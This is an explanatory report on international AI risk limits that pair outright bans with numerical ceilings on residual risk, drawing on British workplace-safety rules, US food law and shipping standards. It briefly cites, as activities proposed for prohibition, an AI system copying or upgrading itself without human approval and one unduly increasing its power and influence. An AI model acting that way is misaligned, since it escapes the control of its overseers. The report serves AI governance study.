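# International AI risk limits that combine prohibitions with numerical ceilings on residual risk

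## Bans, numerical risk limits and why a treaty might use both

A hybrid limit on AI risk is a proposed international rule that bans some AI activities outright and allows others only while their remaining risk stays below a stated number. The idea comes from industrial safety, where Britain's regulator, for example, classes the highest risks as unacceptable and allows those in the range below if they are managed. Scientists and campaigners who want international rules for AI have mostly asked for bans, while specialists in risk management have mostly worked on numerical limits. The argument for combining the two is that each covers a weakness of the other.

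### Risk, residual risk and the two kinds of rule

"Risk" has a narrower meaning in safety engineering than in ordinary speech. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis of many international product-safety standards. The guide defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Benefits are not part of this definition, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that they matter later, when someone has to choose how much risk to accept.

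Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For an AI model, safeguards might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, limiting who can use it, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The same model can therefore pose a much larger residual risk as a free download than behind a guarded online service.

A prohibition bars an activity whatever its benefits. For example, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which would prohibit any AI system that can copy or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help. An inspector enforcing such a rule has to answer a yes-or-no question.

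A risk ceiling is a number: the highest probability of a harm of stated severity, over a stated period, that a rule allows. In symbols, for severity *S*, period *T* and limit *p*:

P(harm of at least severity *S* within *T*) ≤ *p*

Under a well-known numerical ceiling in US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would expect one such failure every 20 years. The figure would mean nothing without the severity of the failure and the period it covers, and much of the work of writing a ceiling goes into defining those two terms.

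A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a risk when nobody can measure the risk itself. The two proxies that AI policy uses most are a model's capabilities and the amount of computation used to train it. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk and training computation a very imperfect one.

### What a ban does well and badly

The main attraction of a ban is that regulators can apply it without knowing how much of a hazard is safe. Since 1960, the Delaney Clause in US food law has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food colouring that causes cancer in people or animals. The legislative record, as described in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), shows why Congress wanted no exceptions. Arthur Flemming, then the health secretary, testified that nobody could say with any assurance how to establish a safe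 dose of a cancer-causing substance. Scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer in test animals but had no reliable basis for judging how much of it was tolerable, so the law required only the first judgment.

The US Navy reasons in a similar way about its submarines. Its SUBSAFE programme, which is meant to keep hulls watertight, certifies a submarine only on evidence from observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Touzet and colleagues report that probability estimates don't count toward certification, because nobody can verify them. Relying on verifiable evidence is a large advantage for a treaty between rivals, because two governments that would never accept each other's risk estimates might still agree on whether an event took place.

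That advantage depends on the wording, though. Under World Economic Forum (2025) guidance, AI prohibitions should cover behaviour that is well defined and measurable, obviously unacceptable, and off limits everywhere. The IDAIS rule on unapproved self-copying comes fairly close to meeting these criteria. Another item on the same list, that no AI system should "unduly increase its power and influence", would leave inspectors disagreeing about what "unduly" means. Precise wording also has drawbacks. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant observed that the more concrete such a line becomes, the further it drifts from the abstract danger it was meant to prevent. Another, at a leading AI company, expected verification to be a nightmare. A third, who had left a leading AI company, called a fixed line "the dumbest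 possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which seems about right.

A ban that allows no exceptions can block products whose risks are trivial, as the Delaney Clause on carcinogenic additives has done for decades. In a 1987 case, the FDA wanted to allow two cosmetic dyes. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of them, Orange No. 17, at one in 19 billion at worst. The agency proposed to treat any risk below one in a million as trivial. That is roughly the risk from eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural mould toxin every 250 days. The court accepted that the dyes' risks were trivial but ruled, "with some reluctance", that the law allowed no exception. It also recognised that the ban could make people less safe. A manufacturer who cannot use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million may switch to a dye that is toxic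 in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million.

The rule also stayed strict when scientists learned more about the risks. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew approval for Red No. 3, a cherry-red food dye, "as a matter of law". The dye had caused cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that doesn't occur in humans, and the agency said in the same notice that the evidence did not support claims of a risk to people.

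For AI, the more serious weakness of a prohibition is that it leaves anything short of the banned conduct unregulated. IDAIS would forbid systems that "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Under this ban alone, a developer whose model gives somewhat less than substantial help would break no rule and would not have to add safeguards, even if a hundred million people used the model.

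### What a number does well and badly

A ceiling closes that gap because it applies to every activity that carries the risk. Koessler and colleagues list other advantages. With a number expressed in deaths or dollars, a regulator can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, whereas separate rules for each might be strict in one field and lax in the other. Setting the number in advance stops a company that has already built an expensive model from then deciding that the risk is acceptable. The company also stays free to find the cheapest safeguards that keep the risk below the ceiling.

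Numerical limits assume that somebody can estimate the risk. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is not true of the most capable AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. The European Union's code of practice for such models calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those methods are. There is also little incident data. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

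A ceiling gives companies a reason to want low risk estimates, and this kind of uncertainty makes such estimates easier to produce. A company that must show a risk below one in 10,000 will be tempted to choose assumptions that give that result. Outside assessors can help, but they work with the same limited evidence.

Some experts think this pessimism is overdone. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought specialists together at the AI Action Summit. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss numerical limits. That is a fair point about when to start, but it doesn't make today's estimates more reliable. The discussion also produced a warning that a precise probability can hide a value judgement. Deciding whether a one-in-a-million risk is safe enough,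 for example, is not a technical question.

### Three layers

A hybrid limit combines a ban with a ceiling on residual risk. Some activities are forbidden to everyone, others are allowed if the developer keeps the residual risk under the ceiling, and those with very little potential for harm carry no special duties. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar scheme with two numerical thresholds, which separate risk that is unacceptable under any circumstances, risk that is acceptable with specified safety measures, and risk that needs no further measures. Their upper threshold is a level of estimated risk, so it fails whenever the estimate is wrong. A hybrid limit names the forbidden activities instead, so it needs no estimate at that boundary.

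American food rules have all three layers. Cancer-causing colourings are in the prohibited layer, and pesticide residues are in the middle one. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Setting Tolerances for Pesticide Residues in Foods* describes how the agency (EPA) assesses how toxic a pesticide is and how much of it people take in from all sources, with separate attention to infants and children. The EPA then sets a maximum residue for each food, provided it finds a "reasonable certainty of no harm". Salt, pepper and vinegar are in the bottom layer, and are listed in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (1977) in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations.

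| Layer | Rule | Food in the United States | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Never, however small the estimated risk | Colourings that cause cancer in people or animals | A system that can copy itself without human approval |
| Allowed under a ceiling | Yes, while residual risk stays below the limit | Pesticide residues up to a set amount | A highly capable model with safeguards around it |
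| Free of special duties | Yes | Salt, pepper, vinegar | A small model with no dangerous abilities |

Other industries also combine hard rules with probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found both in all five they examined: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. Besides its one-in-a-billion figure, aviation requires that an aircraft still be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs the same combination, and that for the gravest harms the probability "must" be zero.

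The survey is good evidence for combining hard rules with numerical limits. It is weaker evidence for bans, since most of its hard rules are tests that allow a design, such as an aircraft, to be used once it passes. No rule can reduce risk to zero either, and even a ban can be broken by states that cheat or laboratories that have accidents. But a ban lets regulators decide without relying on a risk estimate, which may be reason enough to have one where the harm would be irreversible.

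### Tripwires in place of estimates

The middle layer still needs a numerical limit, and the pesticide rules suggest what to do when inspectors can't measure the risk directly. Inspectors test a crate of apples for pesticide residue rather than for the probability that it will make a child ill, and the government can seize the crate if the residue exceeds the limit. That limit is a proxy for the result of a risk assessment the EPA did beforehand. The EPA also requires a practical way of measuring the residue.

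The AI equivalent is a tripwire: a stated capability that triggers required safeguards or a halt once a model has it. A typical example is the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk ceilings, use them to help decide where to set the tripwires, and then rely mainly on the tripwires for decisions until risk estimates improve. They would use the amount of computation only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer examination. The European Union's AI Act uses it this way, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) of training. In a three-layer treaty, such a filter could mark the top of the free layer.

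A tripwire is a looser proxy for harm than a residue limit. Residue limits are based on toxicity studies, field trials and surveys of what people eat. Whether an AI capability leads to deaths depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how well their targets are defended. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk, not risks in themselves. They add that a phrase like "meaningful uplift", common in company rules on biological weapons, identifies a real danger but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. A tripwire can therefore halt a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Unless someone has worked out how a given capability translates into a probability of harm, a treaty that relies on tripwires does not really impose a ceiling on risk.

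### Why one country's limit is not enough

Food safety is largely a domestic matter because foreign food has to cross a country's border to do harm there. Several countries still allow Red No. 3, but the United States can require imported sweets to be made without it. Harm from an AI model can reach a country without passing through customs. Companies offer their models worldwide, and a cyberattack planned with one can hit any connected system, including systems in a country that has banned the model.

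A limit that only one state adopts also leaves its rivals unconstrained. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, warn of a race to the bottom in which companies move to wherever the rules are weakest. Competition can also distort how risk is measured. Many proposals would count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that if the baseline includes what competitors are expected to release, each company can behave recklessly on the ground that the others will. IDAIS proposes to address the problem by making access to global markets depend on whether a country's domestic rules meet a shared standard, as judged by an international audit.

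### Two meanings of "red line"

In much of this debate, "red line" can mean either an outright ban or a limit that depends on safeguards. The Global Call defines red lines as prohibitions on what is too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". The same page counts the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as red lines in operation, although those policies largely work by requiring safeguards once a model reaches a given capability. The 2024 Seoul commitments, which the page also cites, are conditional too, because they concern risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

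Researchers also use "red lines" in different senses. Jackson and colleagues trace red lines to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, but in a footnote they use the term for laws built around measurable risk thresholds. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a red line is a threshold that triggers a large response from developers or governments. Two states could therefore agree to the same sentence about red lines while one believed it had given up a technology and the other believed it had promised to add safeguards.

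Below, "prohibition" means a ban that holds whatever the benefits, and "tripwire" means a capability that triggers safeguards or a halt. "Red line" appears only in names and titles, or where a source's wording matters.

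## How Britain's safety regulator places an unacceptable region above a tolerable one

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, has used a rule of this kind for decades. It published the method for nuclear power stations in 1988, and HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to every hazard the agency regulates, from chemical plants to fairgrounds.

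HSE draws the method as a triangle in which risk rises towards the top. In the unacceptable region at the top, HSE would in principle rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can make it safer. In the tolerable region below it, a company may run a risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity if it keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the broadly acceptable region at the bottom, risks are so small that HSE doesn't usually ask for further action to reduce them. "Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable" here. It means society will live with the risk to get the benefit, as long as somebody controls it properly and keeps checking whether it can be reduced further.

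### Rights, costs and the best available equipment

According to HSE, safety regulators use three basic criteria to decide how much risk to allow. An equity-based criterion assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection, and usually becomes a limit on the risk that anyone may impose on others. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances.

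HSE thought each of these approaches worked badly as a universal rule. Equity-based limits push regulators towards worst-case assumptions, which exaggerate risks and waste money. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk and ignores the view that some hazards are morally wrong to create at all. A rule that always required the best technology would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

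The triangle combines equity, utility and technology. Equity governs the top region because a worker's right not to face an extreme danger doesn't depend on the employer's profits. Below that limit, the question is how much extra safety is worth buying, so utility governs. Technology plays a supporting part in every region, in the form of recognised good practice, which HSE expects companies to follow "irrespective of specific risk estimates". If good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, the company must fit one however briefly anyone uses the machine.

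This floor is useful in any system that relies on risk estimates, because a company can't avoid basic precautions by producing a low estimate. But it works only if the industry has established what good practice is. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the agency's own staff, a new technology may have no relevant good practice. Staff must then work from first principles, comparing the risk with the cost of reducing it. Advanced AI is much closer to that situation than the machine guard is.

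### The numbers

HSE puts figures on the boundaries only for risks of death:

| Risk | Boundary | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of either | Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million a year |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above | 1 in 5,000 a year |

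HSE describes these boundaries as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". They are also looser than they may look, since someone who spent 40 years in a job exactly at the workers' limit would have about a 4% chance of dying from it. The public's limit is ten times stricter and covers people who have a risk imposed on them for society's wider benefit. The lower boundary is an extra one-in-a-million chance of death a year. That is roughly the annual risk of death from electricity, and it is tiny compared with the average person's annual chance of dying, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 averaged over a lifetime.

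HSE says the upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, so even dangerous industries were well inside the workers' limit. One reason is that the limits reflect international agreements and were meant for the activities that are hardest to control. Another is that people often demand action on risks well below the limits. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although deaths at such centres had been rare.

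The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people can rule out a hazard that the individual limits allow. Suppose a chemical plant has 5,000 neighbours and, on average, an explosion there would kill 50 of them once every 2,000 years. Each neighbour's annual risk is only 1 in 200,000, one-twentieth of the limit for members of the public. But the explosion is two and a half times as likely as HSE's limit for such an accident allows.

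HSE based that limit on a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames. It had studied the risk from industrial plants there, and after some improvements ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, and extending it even to larger industrial accidents requires further assumptions. The limit also applies to each site separately, so a country with 100 sites exactly at the limit should expect one such disaster every 50 years.

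In practice, HSE enforced this figure less firmly than the others. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular for inspectors of major chemical hazards, described a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the risk was "purely societally based". It called the top region for such risks "uncomfortably high" instead of intolerable. The societal risk figure is nonetheless the British number closest to the purpose of an AI treaty, which would mainly be concerned with accidents that kill many people at once.

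HSE advises against most new housing near a hazardous plant if a resident's risk of death would be above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the usual limit for the public. It justifies the stricter limit by explaining that turning down unbuilt houses costs little compared with making an existing development safer. The same reasoning favours setting limits on AI systems before companies build them.

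### What a company must do below the limit

The requirement to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) gives a company a reason to keep reducing a risk that is already just under the ceiling, which a simple ceiling would not. The legal test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case in which the Court of Appeal described weighing a risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer can decline a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. In examples from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

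For less obvious cases, HSE uses cost-benefit analysis. In 2001 it valued preventing one death at about £1 million. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that a particular person's life is worth £1 million.

Suppose a new safety valve would reduce the chance of a death at a plant by 1 in 1,000 a year for 20 years. It would prevent 0.02 deaths on average, a benefit worth £20,000 before discounting. An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify buying the valve only at a price up to £20,000, but a gross disproportion test with a factor of 10 would require the company to buy it at any price up to £200,000.

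The appropriate size of the factor is less clear. HSE assumed in its circular that the factor would be at least 1 in the tolerable region and would rise with the risk, and it mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum. In the unacceptable region, a company would have to act almost regardless of cost. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate regulator since 2014, also starts from a factor of 10 for high risks. But ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) contains no formula, and inspectors decide case by case. A company can't argue simply that it lacks the money, because HSE doesn't accept ability to pay as a legitimate consideration.

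### Bans that did not come from a number

An activity can also fall in the unacceptable region without exceeding any numerical limit. HSE will put it there if the risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident that any safeguard would work in practice, or if society refuses to accept the activity, even if experts consider the controls adequate.

The industrial chemical 2-naphthylamine is an example of a hazard that nobody could reliably control. It is a potent carcinogen, and it turns directly from a solid into a vapour, which makes it very difficult to keep out of workers' lungs. Regulations banned its manufacture and use in 1967. HSE's parent body, the Health and Safety Commission, later reconsidered the ban in light of modern controls and kept it. It reasoned that industry had accepted alternatives, so the effort of making the chemical safe to handle would be disproportionate.

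The ban on employing people under 18 in lead smelting, lead refining and lead-acid battery manufacture rests on what society will accept. The original restrictions had mainly ethical reasons, and when the government consulted on new lead regulations in the 1990s, the responses showed that people still objected to young people doing this work. The same regulations also barred women able to have children from these jobs, partly because lead is more dangerous to a foetus than to an adult.

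HSE applies similar reasoning to designs. It said in 2001 that its nuclear inspectors would not license a reactor of the type that exploded at Chernobyl. In that design, cooling water that turns to steam can speed up the nuclear reaction, which produces more heat and more steam. HSE objected to the design itself and did not cite a probability of failure.

A prohibition in an AI treaty would look much like these bans, which name a substance or a job. HSE admits there are very few, because modern technology can control most risks and tighter regulation often reassures the public. Complying with them was also fairly cheap, because industry had substitutes for the chemical and employers could hire other adults for the lead work. A ban on a kind of AI system that companies and governments badly want would be much harder to agree on and to keep.

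Unlike the prohibitions, most of the numerical limits are not legally binding. ONR explains that no law requires a risk to be tolerable. The legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and it applies in all three regions. The triangle is a policy that helps regulators decide where to direct their attention, although a few nuclear limits, such as the maximum radiation dose for workers, are legally binding. A company that uses a banned chemical has therefore broken the law, while one that exceeds the 1-in-1,000 figure has given the regulator strong grounds to suspect that it has. Anyone who copies the triangle into a treaty would have to decide whether a risk in the top region is itself a violation or only strong grounds to suspect one.

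### Exceptions to the top region

Despite the phrase "whatever the benefits", HSE allows an activity to stay in the unacceptable region if there are "exceptional reasons" for it. It gives the example of emergency services staff, who may face an intolerable risk for a short time while saving lives. It also recognises that a ban does not fully deal with a hazard that is already widespread. Asbestos, for instance, is in many existing buildings, and somebody has to remove it before they are demolished. A ban on an AI model would have the same problem once thousands of people had downloaded it.

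Exceptions can last at nuclear sites because some stores of radioactive material exceed ONR's upper limits, and closing them would not remove the material. If a limit isn't legally binding, ONR lets a site continue above it only if the operator can show that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. ONR also wants a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable, and it will consider closing or restricting the site.

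These conditions are sensible, but they depend on a regulator that can inspect the site and reject the operator's excuses. Under a treaty between rivals, each government might want to decide for itself what counts as exceptional. A clause like HSE's could then undo the prohibition.

### Stricter measures as uncertainty grows

HSE can act without a reliable probability of harm. It invokes the precautionary principle when there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the evidence is too uncertain for a normal risk assessment. Good reason can mean a resemblance to something known to be dangerous, or a sound theory of how the harm would come about.

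The less certain the likelihood of an event, the more weight HSE gives to its consequences, and at the extreme it assumes that the event will happen. If the consequences are unknown, HSE deliberately assumes some. For example, it can put a chemical that might cause cancer under strict controls on the assumption that it does. As uncertainty grows, HSE moves towards stricter measures, especially where the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. If the benefits can't justify the risk, it considers a ban.

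This part of the British system seems the most useful for AI because it makes ignorance a reason for more safeguards, while a simple ceiling can make fewer safeguards easier to justify when little is known. HSE also refuses to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it gives some weight to a thorough search that repeatedly finds nothing.

ONR warns that very pessimistic assumptions about a severe nuclear accident may lead an operator to conclude, wrongly, that no further safety measure would help. In that case, a realistic estimate can result in a safer plant. But realistic estimates may miss a "cliff edge", where a small change in the assumptions makes the consequences far worse, so ONR expects operators to test for cliff edges separately.

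ONR does not use the framework for decisions about nuclear security, because an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately, not at a predictable rate like pump failures. For these threats ONR makes a qualitative judgement about who might attack, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and how bad the results could be. Many of the worst AI scenarios involve such an adversary, for example someone who uses a model to help make a biological weapon. The nuclear industry, where the triangle originated, therefore offers little support for a numerical ceiling on misuse.

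### Measuring dose when nobody knows the risk

For many workplace chemicals, scientists can't say how likely a given exposure is to cause disease. As of 2001, HSE therefore regulated the dose instead, limiting the average concentration of a substance in the air, usually over eight hours or 15 minutes.

Where scientists could find a level with no observed harm, they applied a safety factor to it to set an "occupational exposure standard". Many substances that cause cancer or asthma have no identifiable safe level. For these, HSE used a "maximum exposure limit", on the advice of a committee that included employers, employees and scientific experts. The committee looked at what good practice could reasonably achieve in the job where exposure was hardest to control. Employers could not exceed the limit and had to keep exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable.

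HSE placed maximum exposure limits at the boundary between the unacceptable and tolerable regions. The limits therefore served as ceilings, but HSE noted that they did not correspond to 1 in 1,000 or any of its other risk figures. Researchers had estimated how the risk of death from lung cancer varied with exposure to white asbestos, but similar estimates were lacking for most of the other substances. The limits for those substances reflected the exposure levels industry could achieve and did not indicate how many workers would fall ill.

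Inspectors can measure the air in a workshop, as they can pesticide residue on an apple. But a limit based on feasibility will be loose wherever control is difficult. AI tripwires could have the same weakness if companies set them at whatever level their existing safeguards can handle.

### How companies misuse the figures

Many companies that run hazardous plants use HSE's numbers in their own safety decisions, sometimes incorrectly. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) describe the errors they have seen as safety consultants. They focus on a common method in which engineers decide how many independent safeguards a process needs by comparing the expected frequency of an accident with a target.

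A limit on individual risk covers everything that might kill one particular person, and it doesn't change with the number of people exposed. A frequent mistake is to reason that if an individual may face a risk of 1 in 100,000, a group of ten may face only 1 in a million. A limit on societal risk covers how often an accident kills a given number of people. If an accident will kill one of six operators who share the work equally, each operator bears a sixth of the risk. Engineers who confuse the two measures can end up with a target that is far too strict or far too lenient.

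A limit for a whole site also does not specify how much risk a single accident scenario may contribute. Many companies divide the limit by ten, on the assumption that a site has about ten comparable scenarios. Companies also differ over whether to aim for the middle or the bottom of the tolerable region. Stanley and colleagues report that similar plants with similar hazards sometimes have targets that are orders of magnitude apart. Some plants may have too little protection, while others pay for expensive systems they don't need.

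The paper draws on the consultants' experience and doesn't count how often each error occurs, though it cites HSE's earlier view that companies generally justify their targets poorly. HSE says it wrote the framework to explain its own decisions. In 2001 it welcomed companies following the same approach if they allowed for the difference in context, and it repeats on its current website that the framework is not guidance for them. This is slightly awkward because, as Stanley and colleagues point out, HSE has published no other criteria for these risks, and chemical sites that use their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's. A treaty that set a number without specifying whether it applied to a model, a company or the whole world would invite the same confusion on a larger scale.

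### Changes since 2001

HSE states that the framework's principles "have not altered" and that it still relies on them. In a June 2025 update, HSE announced a review of its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors and said that it was moving the framework to new web pages but did not intend to change the principles. ONR has adapted the framework into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites. It measures societal risk by accidents that could kill 100 or more people, and expects new facilities to reach the broadly acceptable region.

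Gross disproportion is under more pressure. In 2025, a taskforce appointed by the government to propose reforms reported that many of the people it consulted blamed a culture of risk aversion on how the industry and its regulators interpret ALARP (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, interim report, 2025). In the taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), its chair, John Fingleton, put risk aversion first among the causes of high costs and delay.

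The final report recommended changing the law so that safety measures need only be "proportionate". *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, traces the idea to a judge in the earlier case *Baker v. Quantum*, who called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In the safety valve example, a factor close to 1 would let the company refuse to pay much more than £20,000. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the taskforce also wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define what level of risk is tolerable. Ministers had in effect done this for Canvey Island.

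The Prime Minister accepted all the recommendations in principle, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025), and the government issued guidance with nine principles for applying ALARP and a related environmental test. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

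## International rules outside AI that pair a ban with a number

International bodies have adopted rules that resemble parts of the British framework, but none of the four closest examples is a complete hybrid limit. Shipping has non-binding numerical risk bands. The rules against carrying life between worlds include an absolute prohibition and numerical limits, but the prohibition and the limits apply to different journeys. International standards for nuclear reactors come close to banning certain accidents but set no figure. The 1974 treaty on nuclear tests sets a firm limit on the size of an explosion, not on risk.

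### Risk bands in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for ships, evaluates many proposed rules using a method called Formal Safety Assessment. According to IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment*, the method was partly a response to the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Britain suggested using it for shipping in 1993, and IMO approved guidelines in 2002. Analysts identify the hazards, estimate the risks, look for ways to reduce them, compare costs with benefits, and recommend rules.

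The method sorts risks into intolerable, ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) and negligible bands. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, found that the limits for individuals are those of the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), with the workers' limit applied to crew and the public's limit to passengers. Most ships would meet these limits.

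For disasters, the shipping figures take the form of an F-N criterion, a limit on how often accidents killing *N* or more people may happen. The limit tightens as *N* rises:

F(*N*) ≤ *k* / *N*

Here F(*N*) is the yearly frequency for one ship and *k* depends on the type of ship. *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry* (Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen, 2015) gives *k* as 0.1 for passenger ferries that carry vehicles, 0.02 for tankers and 0.01 for dry cargo ships. A ferry may therefore have an accident that kills 100 or more people at most once in 1,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 ferries at that limit would average one such accident a year. For accidents that kill 50 or more, the ferry limit is 1 in 500 a year, ten times HSE's figure for a major industrial site.

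Other authorities' limits differ even more. For an accident that kills 100 or more people, Hong Kong's limit for an industrial site is 1 in 100,000 a year and the Dutch limit is 1 in 10 million. The Dutch formula divides by the square of the number of deaths instead of the number itself, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer.

Some of the spread comes from differences in how much society gains from the activity. The shipping limits take account of a ship's economic value, because a fixed limit would be too strict for large ships and too lenient for small ones. Under a fixed limit, owners might replace one large ship with several small ones and increase the total risk. Adjusting for economic value is sensible for ships, but it makes the boundary of the intolerable band depend on benefits, which a prohibition is supposed to ignore.

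Dutch authorities tried applying their criteria for industrial sites to the risk Schiphol airport posed to its neighbours, and the airport greatly exceeded them. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the criteria were unsuitable for an airport, not that the airport was unacceptable. They may be right, but a government could say the same about any limit that blocked something it badly wanted. Spouge and Skjong also recommend treating the shipping limits on large accidents as guidelines, so that exceeding one would be a reason to look for safety improvements but would not prove that the risk was unacceptable.

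IMO is just as cautious in a 2012 text of its revised guidelines. It says that standards for acceptable risk are available, with "none as yet universally accepted", and asks only that analysts state which ones they use. The guidelines also don't bind ships directly. Binding duties come from agreements such as the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which governments can amend after considering a study. An inspector can then check whether a ship has the fire protection SOLAS requires, without estimating anyone's risk of death.

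Since most ships already meet the other limits, decisions usually depend on whether a safety measure costs less than a set amount for each death it prevents. IMO's amount was $3 million, based on 1998 statistics. Spouge and Skjong calculated in 2015 that it should be about $7 million. In *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), Germany and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set and check technical standards for ships, proposed $8.7 million. The $3 million figure was still in the guidelines at the time of that proposal, although it was meant to change with national incomes and life expectancy.

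Governments and industry groups carry out the studies, and a group of experts at IMO reviews them. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) counts more than 15 studies. Several concern bulk carriers, ships that carry loose cargo such as ore or grain. Britain led an international study of these ships, and Japan, South Korea, Greece and IACS submitted others, so no single government controlled the evidence. IACS credits the resulting recommendations with making bulk carriers safer and cites two later papers as showing that the risk fell as expected. IACS is not neutral, because it submitted some of the studies, but a before-and-after comparison of accidents is better evidence than exists for most risk limits.

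More recent studies examined fires on vehicle ferries and container ships, and governments considered their recommendations for amendments to SOLAS.

### Rare disasters in the shipping method

Shipping's long accident records are of little help with the rarest disasters. On the guidelines' example scale, an event is "extremely remote" if it is expected once in 20 years across a world fleet of 5,000 ships, or once in 100,000 ship-years. Nobody can confirm a rate that low from a few years of data on one type of ship.

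Germany and IACS proposed telling analysts not to discard catastrophes merely because they are very infrequent and have no historical data. They also wanted to extend the scale used for an early ranking of hazards. The ranking gives each hazard a frequency score and a severity score, both logarithmic, so that adding them is equivalent to multiplying frequency by harm:

frequency score = 6 + log₁₀(events per ship-year)

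severity score = 3 + log₁₀(equivalent deaths)

The example table for severity stopped at a score of 4, which corresponds to ten deaths. A disaster that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 ship-years has a frequency score of 1 and should have a severity score of 6, for a total of 7. An analyst who treats 4 as the maximum severity score gets a total of 5. This ranks the disaster below an accident that kills one person every 1,000 ship-years, which scores 6, although the disaster causes ten times as many deaths on average.

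The guidelines described the table as only an example, and IMO has since approved a new revision of them. The arithmetic is still a warning for anyone designing a scale for harms with no clear upper limit, including some of the harms feared from AI.

### Samples from places that might hold life

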